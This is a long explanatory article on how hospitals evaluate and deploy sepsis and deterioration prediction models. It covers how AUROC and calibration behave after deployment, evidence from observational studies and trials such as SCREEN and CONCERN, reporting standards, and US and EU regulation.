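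If doctors in this setting treat the patients expected to do well, and the treatment harms neither them nor the other patients, the AUROC after deployment cannot be lower than it was before. This holds however well the model ranked patients in the historical data, so a successful external validation does not show that deployment is safe. Whether the new policy does harm depends on what doctors did before. If they treated everyone, patients with a poor outlook lose a treatment that may have helped them, but if they treated no one, patients with a good outlook gain a treatment.

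The second theorem is about calibration. If a model's predicted risks are correct both before and after deployment, then for each group of patients, either the treatment has not changed or the change has not affected the event rate. This is because correct risks match each group's actual event rate, so if the same predictions are still correct after staff start acting on them, the event rate has not changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

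A hospital shouldn't apply that conclusion too literally to a validation report. If 28 of 1,000 events are prevented in the invented group, its O:E ratio falls from 1 to about 0.97, which is well within the margin of error. A model that is "still well calibrated" may therefore have a small benefit or none.

In the radiotherapy case, a calibration check would have shown a problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. But if the centre responded by recalibrating the model, it would predict 20% survival, the discrepancy would disappear, and the case for withholding radiotherapy would look stronger.

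### When success lowers the AUROC

Most ward alerts are meant to direct extra care to patients at high risk. If the care works, some of the patients with the highest scores don't have the event and count as false positives in the record.

For the invented model, with the same bell curves as before, suppose the response prevents some share of the 800 deteriorations that the model flags, regardless of how high each patient's score is:

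| Flagged events prevented | Deteriorations left | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.93 | 80% | 7.5% |
| Half | 600 | 0.90 | 67% | 3.7% |
| Three-quarters | 400 | 0.86 | 50% | 1.9% |
| All | 200 | 0.74 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the hospital group has prevented 800 deteriorations with a model that, on paper, has never raised a true alert.

A falling AUROC isn't proof of success either. It can fall because the hospital starts admitting different patients or a laboratory changes its equipment. Even when nothing but treatment has changed, a fall can mean harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities in their simple setting:

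| Patients the model directs treatment to | Earlier policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those expected to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those expected to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

A new ward alert is most like the case in the last row. If its AUROC rises after the hospital starts using it, one possible explanation is that the care given in response is harming patients.

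These effects make routine monitoring difficult. A common plan is to track the AUROC and retrain the model on recent data when the AUROC drops. After a successful deployment, patients with alarming vital signs will have fairly good outcomes in the recent data, because staff rushed to treat them. The retrained model therefore gives these patients lower risks, some patients fall below the threshold, and staff stop rushing to treat them. In a simulation summarised in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if developers trained it when a kidney injury model was already in use, because that model had affected the training data.

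Measuring the AUROC only among patients whose alerts nobody acted on gives a biased estimate, because staff tend to ignore alerts for patients who look well.

It is more useful to record who saw each alert, when they saw it, what they ordered and how the patient did. The hospital can then follow treatment rates and outcomes directly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that comparisons of outcomes before and after deployment can be biased by other changes made at the same time, and that the best test is a trial that randomizes caregivers to have the model or not. A hospital could also run the model without showing its alerts on a few randomly chosen wards. The AUROC on those wards would show whether the model had got worse, and the difference in outcomes between those wards and the others would show whether the alerts help. Withholding alerts gets harder to justify as the evidence of benefit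 grows.

### Studies without randomization

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care had measured the care patients received or their outcomes. Two of the three reported fewer deaths, but neither was randomized.

The COMPOSER study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the alerts began with 1,152 in the 145 days after. Boussina and colleagues report that, after the alerts began, deaths in hospital were 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths in five months. Staff completed the full set of recommended sepsis treatments for 53% of patients, compared with an expected 48%.

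The 1.9-point reduction is the difference between actual and expected mortality. Actual mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop of 0.8 points that could easily be chance. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical model of past trends, which predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alerts. That prediction may be right, since the later period ran from December to April, but nobody can check it because both departments had the alerts and there was no comparison group. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

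The number of patients with sepsis also rose, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. Multiplying by the death rates gives about 0.74 deaths a day before the alerts and 0.75 after. More people may have had sepsis that winter. But because the Sepsis-3 definition depends partly on clinicians' orders, an alert that prompts more orders can cause more mildly ill patients to be counted as having sepsis, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. The patients in the two periods were about equally ill on the measures the researchers compared, which counts against this second explanation.

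*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared about 268,000 emergency visits before a sepsis alert was introduced with about 331,000 afterward. Children with sepsis got their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner after the change. Their 30-day death rate went from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all emergency visits, deaths among children with sepsis went from 1.7 to 1.6 per 10,000 visits.

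The other study that found fewer deaths examined TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis focused on 6,877 whose sepsis it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study compared quick responses with slow ones and did not test whether using the system was better than not using it. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster on quieter shifts, or when the signs of infection were clearer and the patient easier to treat. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, but could use only the information in the record.

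Park and colleagues also found, in a non-randomized trial of a cardiac arrest model, that slower responses to alerts and lower compliance with them were associated with worse outcomes. This could be because the alerts work, or because staff on busy wards respond more slowly and patients there do worse for other reasons.

Some hospitals have removed the step where someone decides whether to call for help. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically activates the rapid response team when Epic's Deterioration Index is high. The team was called out more often and fewer inpatients died, but this study too shows only an association.

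Reviewers disagree about whether sepsis alerts reduce deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (95% interval 9% to 29%). A review for AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, concluded that the evidence doesn't support a reduction in adult deaths or length of stay. Pooling reduces chance error but not any bias that the studies share, so the meta-analysis's narrow interval makes the result look more certain than it is.

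### Randomized trials

Trials of alerts for rare events have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deteriorations from 1% to 0.8%, the invented hospital group would need about 35,000 admissions with the alert and 35,000 without. It would also have to randomize whole wards, because nurses who learn from the alerts for some patients may treat the others differently. Randomizing wards raises the number of admissions needed.

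Two smaller trials in emergency departments avoided this problem by looking mainly at how quickly patients with sepsis got antibiotics. The 2026 review that describes TREWS gives the results of both:

| | Cleveland (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022) | Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 285 with the alert, 313 without | 256 with the alert, 318 without |
| Median time to antibiotics without the alert | 3.0 hours | 50 minutes |
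| Median time to antibiotics with the alert | 2.3 hours | 46 minutes |

The Thai model had an AUROC of 0.93, the same as the invented one, and it saved four minutes, though it raised the share of patients treated within an hour from 60% to 68%. The Cleveland trial used Epic's sepsis score, almost certainly version 1, whose pooled AUROC is 0.65. It saved about 40 minutes, and the median patient spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care.

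The Epic score may have ranked patients better in Cleveland than elsewhere, but accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference. Thai staff were already treating half their patients within 50 minutes, which left little for any model to improve. In Cleveland, patients waited three hours, and the alert also went to a pharmacist, who could help get the drugs to them sooner. The trial can't separate the effects of the score and the pharmacist. Tarabichi thinks the two should be tested together. In a statement from Case Western Reserve University, he objects that other researchers had tested the score "in isolation", which isn't how a hospital would use it.

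Like the COMPOSER study, both trials counted only patients who turned out to have sepsis. This is a weakness because an alert can influence who gets that diagnosis.

The largest trial of a sepsis alert, SCREEN, avoided this by counting deaths among all ward patients. It ran in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021, and appeared in *JAMA* in 2025. Its alert was closer to a simple rule than a predictive model, and fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward starts without the intervention and groups of wards switch to it in random order until all have it. The software ran silently on wards that had not yet switched.

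Among 60,055 admissions, in-hospital mortality by day 90 was 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without, according to an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%).

Those two results can both be right. In a stepped-wedge trial, patients who receive the intervention come later on average, which in this trial meant further into the pandemic. Nearly 12% of patients on alert wards had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5% of the others. Mortality that stays level while patients get sicker is an improvement. But the size of the benefit depends on how well the analysis accounts for the pandemic, and Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as only moderate for that reason.

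SCREEN also found signs of harm. With alerts, the adjusted odds were 24% higher for an emergency resuscitation call, 20% higher for starting dialysis, and 30% higher for *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which affects the gut and often follows antibiotic use. Among patients who triggered alerts, 81% received new antibiotics on wards where staff could see the alerts, compared with 72% on wards where they couldn't. A before-and-after study that follows only patients with sepsis can't detect this kind of harm, and Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look at patients without sepsis.

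The strongest evidence for a deterioration model comes from CONCERN, which uses nurses' documentation instead of relying on abnormal vital signs. A trial of the model randomized 74 hospital units in two US health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the model and 0.95% in the others, or one death prevented for every 250 patients.

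CONCERN is designed to pick up clinicians' suspicions, which is usually considered a weakness in a model. Nurses chart more often when a patient worries them, and the model's predictions make the rest of the team aware of that worry. A prediction can be useful if the doctor didn't already share the worry, even though the nurse learns nothing new from it.

Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* also reports that unanticipated transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely with the model. Staff probably moved patients sooner, which may be how the model saved lives. Many deterioration models, including eCARTv5, predict transfers to intensive care. If transfers were the outcome measured, CONCERN would have appeared to make patients worse. Its PPV would probably have risen simply because staff transferred the patients it flagged.

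Cardiac arrest models may soon get a similar test. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes the protocol for VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge randomized trial on general wards in several South Korean hospitals. The research team includes staff of VUNO, a Seoul company.

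## What standards, regulators and hospitals require before a model goes live

Few models have been tested in a trial before a hospital starts using them, so the decision to deploy usually rests on weaker evidence and on what the rules require. As of December 2026, the main research standards cover calibration and clinical utility as well as the AUROC, but hospitals don't have to follow them before deploying a model. The US and EU rules for developers don't require a minimum AUROC, a calibration plot or a decision curve.

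### The research standards

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for reporting studies that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers who follow it state which performance measures they used, such as measures of discrimination, calibration and clinical utility, and why they chose them. They report the results with confidence intervals, along with the number of events, the time horizon and the reason for any threshold. If they balanced the training data, they say whether they then recalibrated the model.

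The checklist covers only reporting. A study with a terrible calibration plot complies as long as it shows the plot.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a different tool, for judging whether to believe a study. It has 16 questions about how researchers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. One is whether they evaluated performance appropriately, for example with "calibration, discrimination, and net benefit". Others concern sample size and whether each input would have been available when staff were meant to use the model. Answering that last question would have exposed the problem with the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which used antibiotic orders as an input.

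Reviewers weigh the answers together, so a "no" to one question doesn't automatically mean a high risk of bias. A study without a decision curve could still get a good rating.

The journal version of the review by Van Calster and colleagues, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), is more specific. It calls four items essential:

- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
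- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for events and non-events.

The review assessed 32 measures against two conditions. A model that predicts the correct risks should get the best expected score, and the measure should either describe only statistical performance or properly account for the harm of each kind of error. Seventeen measures met both conditions, 14 met one, and F1 met neither.

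The last item on the list takes little work to produce and is easy to overlook. For the invented deterioration model, it would show two things that the AUROC of 0.93 does not: about 96% of admissions have a predicted risk below 5%, and about 390 of the 1,000 events are among them.

### The US Food and Drug Administration

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), it must work from medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they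 don't rely primarily on the software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

An alert for cardiac arrest fits this exclusion poorly, because a nurse with minutes to respond can't check how dozens of inputs produced a score. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight. The ward model eCARTv5 has FDA clearance, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) points out that many tools built into health records fall outside the agency's device review.

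The guidance covers which software counts as a device, so it sets no performance standard. For software that does, the FDA assesses the evidence for each product. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after issuing the guidance. Developers therefore have less general advice on what evidence to provide.

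### Disclosure in US health records

A separate federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about the tool, including who paid for it, which patients it is meant for, how its developer validated it and how well it performs. The requirement did not specify which performance measures to report, so a developer could give an AUROC and omit calibration. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) describes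 this as including checks for declining performance.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the HTI-5 rule, ends both duties on 28 December 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects the whole rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year according to Pennic. The total is therefore a poor guide to the cost of disclosure alone.

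Most public comments on the change opposed it. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee these tools. This is the stronger argument, because a committee choosing a sepsis model can't do its job without a validation study, even if a nurse on a night shift has no use for one. The committee can still get the information by requiring it in the purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. The contract should name the four essential items, since the 31 facts never guaranteed them.

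### The European Union

In the EU, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is a medical device. Its manufacturer has to carry out a clinical evaluation and show that the software performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires high-risk AI to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Developers must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Neither law sets a minimum AUROC or requires net benefit, and a developer could declare an AUROC but leave out the calibration plot.

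| Standard or rule | Status | Calibration | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary unless a journal requires it | An example of what to report | Clinical utility is an example |
| PROBAST+AI | Voluntary | Part of an appropriate evaluation | Part of an appropriate evaluation |
| *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* | Advice | Essential | Essential, or a similar measure |
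| FDA guidance on decision support | Interprets a binding law | Not required | Not required |
| US disclosure duty, until 28 December 2026 | Condition of voluntary certification | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
| EU AI Act | Law, not yet applied to medical devices | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |

Regulators have a good reason not to set a minimum AUROC. The same sepsis model scored from 0.67 to 0.94 in one hospital system, depending on the patients and the definition of sepsis, so a developer could pass a threshold of 0.80 by testing on easier patients. No regulator requires a calibration plot either, but the same reason doesn't apply, because a plot is useful without a pass mark.

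### What researchers report and hospitals test

Published studies fall well short of the standards. The reviews of models for heart valve disease and for sepsis after abdominal surgery, described at the start, both found that most studies lacked a calibration check. Both fields are narrow, and neither review gives a rate for clinical prediction as a whole.

In a June 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues want leading journals to reject studies that lack external validation on large independent datasets, or that don't report calibration and uncertainty. Two of their other points are less convincing. They call calibration more transportable than measures such as PPV, but predicted risks can be wrong at the next hospital even when the model ranks patients as well as before. They also suggest choosing models by average net benefit over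 a range of thresholds, without the explicit weights that Millard and colleagues ask for.

Hospitals could make up for missing evidence by testing models on their own patients. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them locally for accuracy, but only 44% had tested them for bias. Presumably, a hospital that had calculated only an AUROC could still report that it had tested for accuracy.

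Developers' figures are a poor substitute for a local test. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports further results from the review by Patel and colleagues, which covered 22 studies of Epic's tools at 34 sites. The average AUROC was 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, 0.70 for predicting readmission and 0.62 for predicting missed appointments. The averages were consistently lower than Epic had reported, and for three models they fell below Epic's confidence intervals. Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models and that it advises customers to validate models locally.

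### Epic's second sepsis model against the list

Two large evaluations of the second version of Epic's sepsis model came out in 2026, which makes the model a fair test of the four-item list. Both report AUROCs, and Dutta and colleagues also drew decision curves, which showed a benefit only at low thresholds.

Calibration is harder because the score isn't a probability and its meaning varies between sites. A hospital can't check calibration until it works out what share of its own patients with a given score develop sepsis. Without this step, a committee that decided a review was worthwhile at a 10% risk wouldn't know which score should trigger it. The plot of risks by outcome also needs this step, because a plot of raw scores would apply only to the hospital that drew it.

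Reviewers using PROBAST+AI would also ask whether researchers identified the outcome without using the model's inputs. The SEP-1 definition of sepsis, which gave the model its highest AUROC, overlaps with those inputs.

### Silent testing

A silent test, like the one Dutta and colleagues ran on Epic's model, uses live data but hides the scores from clinicians. Testing on old records can make a model look better than it will be in use, because the records may include a laboratory result that reached the chart hours after the blood was drawn, or a diagnosis entered later. In a silent test, the model has only the data that has arrived when it calculates each score.

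Some problems show up almost as soon as testing starts. Suppose a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year tests the invented model and flags patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more. If the predicted risks are accurate, the hospital should see about one alert a day. If the developer balanced the training data and forgot to correct the risks afterward, it would see about 27 a day.

Other things take much longer to learn. At the hospital group's current cut-off, with a true sensitivity of 80%, a typical test would give these results:

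| Length of silent test | Admissions | Alerts | Events | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1,670 | 180 | 17 | 56% to 93% |
| Six months | 10,000 | 1,070 | 100 | 71% to 87% |
| Two years | 40,000 | 4,280 | 400 | 76% to 84% |

After a month, the hospital knows how many alerts to expect per shift, but the model could be missing anywhere from one event in 14 to nearly half of them. After six months, the hospital also has enough events for a first check of calibration, but not for separate results in small groups of patients.

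The silent period is also the last time the hospital can easily measure the model before clinicians' responses to its alerts start to change outcomes. A hospital that skips the silent test has no baseline unaffected by those responses to compare against when the model's AUROC later falls.

A silent test can't show whether staff would notice the alerts, get tired of them, or do anything differently because of them. It also can't confirm that the model found sepsis nobody suspected, because the record won't show those cases.

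### Do these demands delay useful tools?

Many people in government and industry think regulation holds back good software. According to Covington, critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance argued that it discouraged new tools by adding conditions that weren't in the law. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA commissioner said the 2026 revision was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They add that the agency didn't ask for public comment before making the changes, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

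Delaying a model's deployment can lead to avoidable deaths. In the trial of CONCERN, the model based on nurses' documentation, units that used it had about one fewer death for every 250 patients. If a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year could expect the same benefit, a six-month silent test would mean about 40 more deaths than using the model during that time. It is also uncomfortable to store a warning that a patient is deteriorating and show it to no one.

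But the hospital could expect that benefit only because researchers had already run a trial. A model with that kind of evidence needs a much shorter silent test, perhaps long enough only to check the data feed and the number of alerts. Most models have no such evidence. Under the assumptions used earlier, the invented model prevents 28 of every 1,000 events, so a six-month delay would mean about three more deteriorations. The hospital has to weigh those deteriorations against the chance that the alerts do harm. The SCREEN trial found signs of harm even though its sepsis alert lowered mortality.

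The objection also applies much less to some requirements than to others. A researcher who has calculated an AUROC already has the predictions and outcomes needed for a calibration plot and a plot of risks by outcome. If the model gives risks, a decision curve additionally requires only a range of thresholds agreed with clinicians. This work should delay a model by a few weeks at most, although the calibration plot may show that the study was too small.

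Local validation is a heavier burden and is unrealistic for some hospitals. A small hospital with about 20 events a year can't improve on a large study from elsewhere by running a silent test for a year. Requiring every small hospital to validate each model alone would mostly keep models out of these hospitals. A small hospital could instead pool its results with similar hospitals, use a model that others have tested widely, and run a short silent test to catch gross errors. A large health system can collect 100 events in weeks, so it should validate models locally.
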